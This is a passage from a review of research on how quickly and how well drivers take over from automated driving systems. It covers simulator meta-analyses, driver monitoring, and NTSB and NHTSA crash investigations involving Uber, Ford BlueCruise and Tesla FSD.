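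Even longer delays occur when drivers are under no pressure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical takeovers. Some of the slowest drivers may have been taking their time, so the upper figure doesn't show how they would behave in an emergency. The range is also wide enough that an average is a poor guide to what a particular driver will do.

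An experiment with 50 participants may not include anyone who needs 15 seconds to take over, even if one in 1,000 drivers on the road does. Zhang and colleagues warn that such extreme takeover times may cause crashes, for example when the driver is asleep, and that their data cannot show which time budget is safe.

### Where newer reviews agree

Newer reviews confirm that people take over more slowly when they have more time, but their estimates of the effect differ. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* combines 51 studies and finds that takeover time increases by 1.8% for each extra second of time budget. Sekadakis, in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, estimates an increase of 0.11 seconds per extra second. At that rate, going from five seconds to ten would lengthen the average takeover by about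 half a second, leaving drivers most of the extra time for the manoeuvre.

The evidence on side tasks is also fairly consistent. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024) covers 42 papers and finds that drivers take longer to take over when a task occupies their eyes and mind, and longer still when it also occupies their hands. A purely mental task seems to have less effect. Goodridge and colleagues found that a memory task had no consistent effect on how fast or how well drivers took over, although the researchers suspect it might matter more when drivers have to change lanes or look for hazards.

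The findings conflict most clearly on the effect of traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slows takeovers, but in the 51-study analysis, drivers took over 10.8% faster with each step towards heavy traffic, possibly because they were more attentive. The experiment by Körber and colleagues supports the older finding that traffic slows takeovers. Young drivers without a side task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. An experiment that varies only the traffic is better evidence than a comparison of studies that also differ in other ways.

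The two analyses also appear to contradict each other on urgency, which the newer one associates with takeovers that are 36.7% longer. This may be partly because the newer analysis treats urgency and time budget as separate factors, while Zhang and colleagues mostly defined urgency by the time budget. An urgent request could then lead to a longer takeover than a calmer one with the same time budget, perhaps because the situation is harder to understand. This explanation is a guess, and the older finding fits the individual experiments on time budgets better.

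### Adaptive time budgets

Experimenters often give drivers seven seconds to take over, while Mercedes-Benz gave them ten on the road. Liang and colleagues reviewed experiments that led to recommendations ranging from five to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers had different aims. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, but this is better evidence of what they found comfortable than of how much time they needed to avoid a crash. If a request comes very early, a driver may look up, see an empty road and assume it was a false alarm.

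In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose adjusting the time budget to the driver and the situation. The car would predict the takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre. They tested the idea with 57 drivers who each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with a fixed budget of seven seconds. After each takeover, the drivers rated their performance and their fear of a crash, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

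Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds. Those with five or six seconds left after their first input were the most satisfied and least worried, and they braked more gently than drivers with less time left. Liang and colleagues conclude that a buffer of five to six seconds works best.

The experiment's design does not fully support that conclusion. Every driver had seven seconds, so those with five or six left must have taken over within one or two. The experiment therefore compared fast takeovers with slow ones and did not test what happens when the same driver gets more time. The fast drivers may have been more skilled or faced an easier situation.

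The resulting rule uses the buffers that drivers said they preferred. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. In the worked example, the driver with a predicted time of 2.15 seconds would get a budget of 8.50 seconds, and the one with 3.25 would get 8.55, so the slower driver would get almost no extra time. The budget also drops abruptly just above three seconds. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, but one with 3.1 would get only 8.40. A carmaker would have to smooth out this drop before using the rule.

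The average difference between the rule's budgets and the drivers' preferred ones was 13% smaller than with a fixed seven-second budget. The gain is modest, especially since the researchers seem to have tested the rule on the same preferences they used to create it. The participants never drove with an adaptive budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have made them safer or more comfortable.

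The car would also have to predict the takeover time before making the request. Liang and colleagues tried to predict it from spare capacity, the difference between what drivers felt able to do and what the task seemed to demand. Adding 13 characteristics such as age and driving skill to this measure did not significantly improve the prediction. However, the drivers rated their capacity in a questionnaire after each takeover, so a car on the road would need another way to estimate it beforehand.

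Adaptive time budgets are of limited use in emergencies. At 100 km/h, a budget of 8.5 seconds requires the car to recognise the hazard about 236 metres away. If the software misses the hazard, the car does not request a takeover. The proposal is mainly for situations that are not time-critical. Liang and colleagues say that when another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car should request a takeover or act immediately.

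### What the stopwatch misses

*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) reports that of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, 124 used simulators, three took place on roads and two on test tracks. Participants in a simulator know that a crash will not hurt them, which may slow their responses. They also know that they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen, which may make them respond faster. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

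More realistic simulators did not produce clearly different takeover times. Studies with basic equipment averaged 2.67 seconds, while those with a moving platform or a real car averaged 2.57. This is mildly reassuring, but even a moving platform cannot make participants fear for their lives. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators may correctly show which conditions slow people down, even if the exact times are different on the road.

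Many participants had some idea that a takeover request was coming. The Delft drivers practised takeovers, were told to respond promptly and heard a request within a minute of each automated drive starting. In the meta-analysis, people who could anticipate the request responded about half a second faster. Green, summarising a 2021 paper by De Winter, Stanton and Eisma, says that the tests are too short for participants to get bored or come to trust the system too much. Someone who has ridden in a robotaxi 200 times without incident is likely to be much less ready to take over than these participants were.

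The biggest gap for emergencies comes from which takeovers Zhang and colleagues included. They counted only those that followed a takeover request or a critical event, because they needed a starting point for timing. They also excluded studies in which the hazard and the request appeared at different times, because it was unclear which one the driver had responded to. Only 34 of the 520 mean takeover times came from conditions without a request.

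Wang and Zhou reviewed 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars with Level 2 systems. In 65.6% of those involving braking or steering, the driver began to intervene while the system was still active. The recordings show when the driver acted and when the system switched off, but usually not when the driver first noticed a problem, so they cannot provide a takeover time comparable with the 2.72 seconds from the laboratory.

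A flood or a hostile crowd creates the same difficulty. If people gather around a car over a minute, the danger has no obvious starting point. The occupant may spend most of that minute deciding whether to intervene, while the movement to take control takes a second or two. An experiment that uses a beep to tell the occupant to take over measures the movement but removes much of the hesitation.

The passenger approaching floodwater at 40 mph in the earlier example had about two and a half seconds to act. Participants in the most urgent experiments took 2.25 seconds on average, which would have left the passenger a quarter of a second. The passenger might be faster, because pressing a stop button is simpler than steering around a wreck. However, the meta-analysis covers only people who took over the driving, so it cannot show how long the passenger would hesitate before pressing the button.

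## Experiments on whether the driver is ready

A driver can have both hands on the wheel two seconds after a takeover request and still not know that the road ahead is flooded. Takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes. The outcome then depends on the driver's ability to understand the scene, choose a sensible action and steer steadily, which can take much longer to return.

### Seeing, understanding and steering

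*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and divided a takeover into physical, visual and mental parts, any of which can finish last. For example, a driver who is eating may still be looking for somewhere to put the food after deciding to brake.

The mental part depends on situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the vehicle, understanding its significance and anticipating what is about to happen. A driver approaching a flood has to see the water, realise that it may be too deep to cross and expect the car in front to stop in it. A glance may be enough to see the water, but judging its depth takes longer.

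Researchers often measure situation awareness with a questionnaire. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 people took over a simulated car and answered questions about their surroundings, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong one. They scored 3.87 on average in runs without a collision and 2.79 in runs with one. This fits the idea that people crash because they know less about the scene, but the sample is small, and a crash might make it harder to remember what was on the road.

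Other experimenters time the steps of a takeover separately. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) recorded when drivers first looked at the side mirror and the speedometer. The mirror is important because a driver who takes over quickly but swerves around a stationary lorry without checking it may hit a car in the next lane.

Steady steering seems to return last. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), also in the review, the automation switched off either after six minutes or once the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. In the second case, drivers needed about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it fully, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.1 kilometres.

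Those 40 seconds are a poor estimate for a driver who was watching the road, because the automation switched off at an especially bad moment. Unsteady steering also doesn't always cause a crash. On an empty motorway the car may only wander within its lane, but on a narrow road between a fire engine and a ditch there is no room to wander.

Practice helps with steering too. Russell and colleagues (2016) found that drivers made more steering corrections after a takeover than in ordinary manual driving, but that the difference disappeared after ten repetitions.

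### Braking and steering after a takeover

Researchers often judge how well people drive after a takeover by the minimum time to collision. This is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing it, taken at the most dangerous moment. A car 20 metres from a wreck and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers also measure how hard the driver brakes, how much the car moves within its lane and how often it crashes. McDonald and colleagues found so many different measures that they could not easily combine the results.

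Still, many of the studies agree that drivers with less time to take over come closer to a collision, brake and steer harder, and crash more often. They are also more likely to brake rather than change lanes. Side tasks also make drivers more likely to brake, perhaps because braking gives them more time to decide. Handheld devices impair driving more than mounted ones.

Braking first is sensible when floodwater is ahead and nobody is following closely. It may be wrong when a fire is approaching from behind, or when the driver has to steer around someone who wants the car to stop.

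It is hard to tell from the review whether these drivers chose badly or just started late. If a driver holding a phone begins to brake one second later than usual, she has to brake harder even if her judgement is perfect. An earlier warning would solve the problem if lateness is the cause, but would help less if the driver misunderstands what she sees.

Gold and colleagues (2017) combined earlier experiments and found that takeovers took longest at about 16 vehicles per kilometre and were faster in both lighter and heavier traffic. They suggest that drivers quickly see they can change lanes on a nearly empty road and must brake on a full one, but have to look for a gap in moderate traffic. This pattern could partly explain why other analyses disagree about whether traffic slows takeovers. In an evacuation, a driver may face a similar decision with less familiar options, such as crossing a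 kerb or using the opposite carriageway.

### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, the system reaches a limit or stops working without alerting the driver. McDonald and colleagues found few experiments on such failures. In Merat and colleagues' experiment, the automation switched off when the driver looked away, which only roughly approximates a car that keeps driving towards a flood.

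Strand and colleagues (2014) tested what happened when a car's speed control failed without alerting the driver. Some participants used adaptive cruise control, which controls the speed while the driver steers. Others used a Level 2 system that controlled both speed and steering. After a complete failure, the Level 2 group more often reached a point where they could no longer avoid a collision. Steering may have kept the first group more involved and helped them notice the failure sooner.

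*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports that all 32 participants drifted into the oncoming lane when a simulated Level 2 system reached its limit in a bend. Their steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, including the time needed to get their hands on the wheel. This can be too slow. A simple calculation shows that a car going straight on at 80 km/h in a bend with a radius of 300 metres is about 1.8 metres off course after 1.5 seconds, and a typical car has less than a metre to spare on each side of its lane.

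The same participants experienced phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. They could override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so. Half of the participants had received the kind of information that a real owner's manual contains, and at least nine of those 16 failed, since only seven people succeeded overall. Written instructions are therefore weak preparation for a driver whose car stops in front of smoke and who can escape only by driving forward.

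Hazards can also surprise drivers when the system is working. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people using Level 2 reacted later to hazards and came closer to a collision than people driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard became urgent. For example, they might ease off the accelerator when a pedestrian walked towards the kerb, while a driver supervising the system can wait to see what the car does.

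Even experiments on silent failures can give participants a hint that a failure is coming. Participants in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* supervised a simulated car through bends in a series of 15-second trials, with their hands loosely on the wheel.

Some cars have a display that shows the objects they have detected. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a driver describes an object on the road that was missing from the display. The driver had not seen it either, and took over only after their fiancé pointed it out. An object's absence from the display is a useful clue that the car has not detected it, but only to someone who has seen the object on the road. A passenger without any controls can also help by alerting the driver, if there is one.

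### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether attentive drivers would intervene in time. They ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track, using highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act.

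Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

According to the researchers, the drivers who crashed saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to handle it. Half an hour of good automated driving had given them reason to expect this. A warning at the start that the system has limits may not outweigh that experience.

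With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 19% to 39%. Some participants may have thought a garbage bag was harmless, or assumed that the researchers would not let them hit a real car. Either would make the result less applicable to public roads. But drivers there may have had months of good experience with their car, not 30 minutes, which could make the expectation stronger.

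A flood can easily cause this mistake, because a car that slows down for water, as in San Antonio, seems to have recognized the danger even if it will not stop.

The evidence is mixed on whether lowering drivers' trust in the automation would help. According to McDonald and colleagues' review, Körber and colleagues (2018) found longer takeover times and more crashes among drivers who trusted the automation more, while Gold and colleagues (2015) found fewer crashes among such drivers. The difference may partly depend on when researchers asked about trust, since drivers who have just crashed will probably give a lower rating than before. General trust is also less relevant than whether the driver expects the car to react to the particular obstacle.

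### Tired, asleep or drunk

Automated driving tends to make people tired because they have so little to do. In an experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), people detected fewer signals and reacted more slowly as a 40-minute simulated drive went on. This agrees with Bainbridge's doubts about how long anyone can watch a machine effectively.

The effect on takeovers is less clear. Feldhütter and colleagues (2017) found that drivers looked back at the road more slowly in the twentieth minute of an automated drive than in the fifth, but did not take over significantly later. Several other experiments also found no significant delay among tired drivers. In one by Gonçalves and colleagues (2016), drowsy drivers took over as quickly as the others but made sharper sideways movements afterwards, so a simple reaction test could miss their impairment.

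Vogelpohl and colleagues found that both drowsy drivers and those tired from a monotonous task tended to brake rather than steer. Side tasks can reduce tiredness from monotony. A driver watching a film may be more awake than one staring at an empty motorway, but also less likely to know that a car is overtaking.

There is much less evidence on waking from sleep. McDonald and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wan and Wu (2018) in which napping was one of several activities before a takeover. With short time budgets, people who had been sleeping, watching a film or typing came closer to a collision than those who had been reading or watching the road. A summary table in their review shows the opposite, but the description in the text fits better with the other findings.

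That comparison puts sleepers in the same group as people who were awake, so it doesn't show the separate effect of waking up. A short nap in a simulator may also involve little sleep. Someone who has slept deeply for an hour can stay groggy for several minutes after waking, far longer than the typical time budget of seven or ten seconds. A Level 3 car should therefore keep its driver awake or be able to stop safely without the driver's help.

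K. Wiedemann and colleagues (2018) found that drivers with more alcohol in their blood took over later, kept less steadily to their lane and braked or accelerated more sharply. The effect on speed control was especially strong when they had to change lanes. This matters for the proposal to let drunk robotaxi passengers override the car. Someone too drunk to change lanes safely may still be able to press a stop button, though the experiment did not test one.

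### The 2026 readiness studies

Researchers at Villanova University published two analyses of the same experiment in 2026. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues tested how the type of hazard and a mental task affected 38 licensed drivers with an average age of 28. In a simulator, the car drove itself until a voice asked the driver to take control. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a stationary vehicle blocking the left lane.

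Each driver faced both hazards with no side task, during a conversation, and during a listening version of the hardest memory task from the Delft experiment. The researchers recorded the car's movements, the drivers' heart rate and sweating, and the blood oxygen in the front of their brains. Drivers also rated how demanding each event was.

The type of hazard affected the driving far more than the side task did. With no task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first input until they had dealt with the pedestrian, compared with 8.6 seconds for the blocked lane. They also braked harder for the pedestrian and varied their speed more. The side tasks did not significantly affect how long the manoeuvre took.

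A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, because stopping for a pedestrian can take longer than driving around a wreck. The simulator also recorded the car's movement only once a second, which is too infrequent to capture short bursts of braking. But the researchers' explanation is plausible, because a driver has to keep checking what a pedestrian will do next, whereas a wreck stays where it is.

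Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers showed fewer sweating responses during the memory test and the conversation than with no task, and they rated events with the memory test as less mentally demanding. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car and waiting for something to go wrong is itself a strain. Alternatively, participants may have neglected the side task because they expected a takeover. Neither the task nor the hazard had a clear effect on heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats.

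Azimi and colleagues use these results to argue that carmakers could give drivers a simple task to keep them engaged. The results are too weak to justify that, because the tasks did not clearly improve the driving, and fewer sweating responses do not show that a driver is better prepared.

The second analysis asks whether drivers' condition in the days before a test could help explain their performance. Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering through Time*, describe how participants wore a sensor wristband for seven days before the simulator session and answered up to four short surveys a day about stress, mood and sleep. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in each measure came from lasting differences between people:

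Share = variance between people / (variance between people + remaining variance)

Differences between people accounted for 82% of the variance in heart rate variability during sleep (1,066.67 / (1,066.67 + 238.21)), so a person's value from one week could serve as a fairly stable baseline. They accounted for 39% of the variance in stress and only 15% in sleep quality. Sleep quality changed a lot from day to day, so a monitoring system would need recent information about how someone slept.

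The study did not test whether any of these measurements predict how well a person takes over. Drivers responded most slowly when a conversation coincided with the pedestrian hazard. But when the hazard was the same, response times did not differ significantly between any of the side tasks, or between a side task and no task, after correction for multiple comparisons. These results do not support the researchers' description of conversation as delaying takeovers.

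Every driver in both analyses faced the pedestrian before the blocked lane, which is an important weakness because practice could have made the later takeovers faster. The participants were mostly young people from a university community. The two papers cannot confirm each other because they describe the same drivers.

### What driver monitoring can detect

A driver-monitoring system uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is ready to take over. A camera locates the driver's head and eyes, and software calculates where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road for too long, the car gives a warning. Cameras can also show whether the driver has turned around or is holding something, and sensors in the steering wheel can detect the driver's hands. Researchers are testing heart rate, sweating and brain activity as additional signs of stress or tiredness.

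These signs can show that some drivers are not ready, such as those whose eyes are closed or who are reaching for a bag on the back seat. Proving that a driver is ready is much harder. A system that checked only gaze and hands would probably have classified the 21 drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiment as ready.

Physiological signals are also difficult to interpret. A racing heart may mean that the driver has seen the wildfire, or that she is arguing on the phone. In the Villanova experiment, one example participant's brain oxygen rose during the memory test, but in the full analysis, average brain oxygen was lower in some side-task conditions than in the comparison condition. A carmaker could not safely use such results to set a single threshold for all drivers.

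A more sophisticated system could compare the driver's gaze with the position of a hazard. If the car detects a pedestrian on the left and the driver has looked only to the right, it can direct her attention to the pedestrian. This does not work for a hazard that the car has not detected, because the software has no position to compare with her gaze. Even if her gaze rests on the floodwater for three seconds, the camera cannot show whether she thinks the water is deep or expects the car to stop.

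The driver may also be wrong about what the car is doing. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists two common problems with Level 2 systems: drivers misunderstand what the system can do, and they lose track of which mode it is in. A driver who wrongly thinks the automation is on may watch the road attentively while waiting for it to brake.

One way around this is to have the person drive and the automation step in when an eye tracker detects distraction. De Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested such systems in a simulator with 91 participants, including groups who supervised automation instead. The researchers proposed not telling drivers when the backup was active, so that they would be less likely to rely on it. This approach keeps the driver involved but gives up the main benefit of Level 3, which is being allowed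 to look away.

### Fog, smoke and frightened drivers

Some experimenters have tested drivers in poor visibility. According to McDonald and colleagues' review, S. Li and colleagues (2018) found that drivers reacted faster in clear weather than in fog. In rain, snow or fog, they came closer to collisions and steered less steadily. Louw and colleagues (2015) found that how sharply drivers braked or accelerated differed more between automated and manual driving in light fog than in heavy fog. Perhaps drivers who have been watching the road lose much of their advantage when they can see little.

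These are the closest results to driving through wildfire smoke, and they suggest that takeovers would be slower and rougher in smoke than in clear air. Unlike fog, though, smoke can make drivers cough and can mean that a fire is approaching. The review does not include smoke among its weather conditions or mention hostile people in its account of driving environments.

Experiments with ordinary obstacles predict how fast a driver can grab the wheel in a flood better than they predict what the driver will decide to do. A wrecked car has clear edges and participants know they should avoid hitting it, but floodwater has no marked point where it becomes too deep. The best response to a flood may also be to turn around rather than try to get past the water.

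The Villanova experiment offers a small clue about riots. If one moving pedestrian leads to longer and more varied manoeuvres than a wreck, a crowd will probably be harder still. But the pedestrian was not trying to stop the car or break its windows, as rioters might. A driver in a riot has to avoid hurting people while escaping from some of them, and may not know who is dangerous.

Fear could help by ending the hesitation that Victor and colleagues observed. A driver who is frightened of the water may brake without waiting to see what the car does. Fear can also narrow attention, so a driver staring at a man with a knife may overlook a cyclist beside the car. It may make a driver accelerate when there is no safe path. Simulators are a poor way to find out which effect is stronger, and researchers cannot ethically put participants in real danger.

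*Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal* describes a milder experiment, in which older people made six trips with an automated driving system while researchers studied their bodily arousal and eye movements. On one trip, the car stopped unexpectedly for a hazard. A similar experiment could add rising water or a shouting actor and give participants a stop button. It would show whether frightened people press the button sooner and how often they press it when they should not.

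## Crashes and road data from cars with a driver on board

On public roads, as in simulators, drivers who receive a takeover request usually respond within a few seconds. But in three fatal crashes that US investigators reconstructed in detail, the system missed or misjudged the hazard and gave no useful warning, while the driver was probably looking at a screen.

Crash investigators can often establish what the driver and the system did, and when, to within a fraction of a second, but they study only crashes. Researchers who test drivers on public roads also record successful takeovers, but they cannot ethically expose anyone to a real emergency. Regulators collect reports from whole fleets, but these often have too little detail to time a takeover.

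### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber eventually wanted its software to drive unsupervised, but at this stage an operator in the driver's seat had to supervise it, just as a Level 2 driver must.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, examined the car's data and cabin video. The timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

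| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
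| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision but suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages at 39 mph | Starts steering left |
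| 0.7 after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

The software detected the woman early but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. Uber had also not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately suppressed the braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator act, but did not signal to her that the second had begun. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow gently, even though braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

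The operator took over 0.18 seconds after the alert, far faster than in any normal experiment. That is too fast for anyone to hear an alarm, understand it and turn a wheel, so she was almost certainly reacting to what she had seen when she looked up. She took over about 5.6 seconds after the first radar detection. Neither takeover time describes her reaction well, because she reacted about one second after her eyes were on the road.

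The operator could have avoided the crash by looking up earlier. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second. A driver who braked two seconds later would have had 34 metres left, and the car could have stopped in about 22 metres at 0.92 g, the braking that police estimated was possible on that road. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to brake, the simulator average, would have had slightly less than 20 metres left and would have reached the woman's position at about 15 mph, unless she had already walked clear. These calculations assume that a driver would have noticed her at that distance in the dark. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

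Earlier on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That response time is close to what experiments would predict, but being able to respond that quickly didn't help when the system misjudged the pedestrian and sounded the alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Training didn't keep the operator's attention on the road either. She had completed a three-week course and driven the route 73 times in automated mode, but on this trip she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. One lap earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without incident. The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by her being distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the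 contributing factors.

The collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo built into the car might have done better than the human backup, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was active. In Volvo's simulations, they would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Still, the emergency brake would have had to work only in the last moments, while the operator had to stay alert for the whole shift.

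### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Customers driving Level 2 cars have crashed after similar lapses of attention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads but requires them to keep watching the road.

A Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio at night on 24 February 2024. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, died.

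The Ford had a camera that monitored the driver's eyes. Twenty-nine seconds before the crash, and again at 8 seconds, the system alerted him to look at the road. During the last five seconds, he mostly looked at the central screen, which would have shown directions to a charging station. He glanced ahead three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. The car travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds, and he was looking at the road for at most about 13 of those metres. Neither he nor the system braked or steered. A driver ahead of him had just avoided the Honda by changing lanes quickly.

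The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It started a timer when he looked away and gave its first warning after five seconds, but even a very short glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could spend nearly all his time looking at the screen without triggering another warning. A better system would add up the time spent looking away over a longer period.

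The driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". Perhaps he believed it, since he had looked up repeatedly. His statement is a good reason not to rely on drivers' memories to judge how well they supervise.

Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a motorway work zone with a 45 mph limit, pushing it into a second stopped car. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered. NTSB concluded that she failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. The car's camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held in the same line of sight.

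In Philadelphia, as in San Antonio, a car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles. Both crashes began like the test-track experiment on expectation. But drivers in the experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at, while the San Antonio driver had barely looked at the road, so reminders to look ahead might have helped him more than the test-track drivers.

These crashes are also weak evidence about how an attentive, sober driver would handle an emergency, but they show what a system can miss. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary car ahead, high speed and darkness probably exceeded the limits of the Fords' warning and emergency braking systems. A driver approaching an abandoned car during a night-time evacuation could face the same conditions.

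### Takeover requests on public roads

At Level 3, drivers may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. Researchers have given drivers these requests in real traffic to study how they respond.

In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) tested 30 Volvo employees on a ring road in Gothenburg with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. The car appeared to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was driving it with a hidden wheel and pedals. Participants were told that this person was there for safety. The researchers compare the system to Level 4, but participants had to respond when asked, so their task was closer to a Level 3 driver's.

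After four to six minutes, a tone sounded and a message appeared in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel. The driver had six seconds to end the automated drive by holding down two buttons on the wheel. Each participant did this four times, not counting practice, and the researchers coded the direction of the driver's gaze ten times a second.

On real roads, drivers looked at the road ahead 75% of the time in manual driving and 41% in automated driving. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study in which the share fell from 74.5% to 54%. At least in this comparison, then, drivers did not disengage more in the simulator than on real roads. Differences in traffic or in the tasks available could account for some of the difference between the two studies' results.

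Individual glances away also became much longer. In manual driving, the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. With automation, 7% lasted more than 20 seconds, and one lasted about five minutes, almost the whole automated drive.

The takeover request at first drew drivers' eyes away from the road. When it sounded, 37% of drivers were looking ahead, but one second later only 8% were, because most had turned to the instrument cluster. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its level during manual driving. At 80 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in that time.

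Some of the delay probably came from the display. A red bar shrank to show the time remaining, and two more bars moved together while the driver pressed the buttons, which gave the driver a reason to keep looking down. A message projected onto the windscreen might keep the driver's eyes closer to the traffic. A carmaker that measured only the time to the button press could easily miss this problem.

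Drivers took over reliably in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023). The 30 participants each received four requests, probably during the same drives, and all of them switched the automation off within ten seconds. In 72% of cases, they looked at the instrument cluster before putting their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal. The result does not prove that everyone took over within six seconds, the limit in the Gothenburg experiment.

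If the takeovers were independent, 120 successes without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%, or one in 40. The actual uncertainty is larger because the takeovers came from only 30 people. A carmaker selling thousands of cars would need much more evidence before relying on every driver to respond.

The ten seconds are hard to compare with the simulator average of 2.72 seconds, because pressing two buttons for more than half a second takes longer than braking and these drivers were not about to hit a wreck. The order of events may be more informative. Drivers ended automation before they had looked at the road properly, so they had control of the car before they were ready to deal with what was ahead.

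Pipkorn is more optimistic in her doctoral thesis, where she concludes that automation's effects appear less severe in realistic settings than they did in earlier research. When the takeover request came before the critical event, drivers generally handled the event about as well as they did in a manual baseline. This is encouraging for a motorway exit or a road closure that the car can identify in advance, but it provides little evidence about how drivers would handle floodwater that the car has failed to detect.

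Records from owners who had used Level 3 cars for months would be better evidence about routine use than these short drives with a researcher on board. However, BMW's system and the American version of Mercedes-Benz's worked only at low speeds, so records from those cars would mainly cover slow traffic, where a late takeover is much less dangerous than at 120 km/h.

### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

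NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, warns drivers in time when its cameras no longer have a clear view. FSD relies on cameras alone and is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. By 18 March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and had moved to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect the conditions or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

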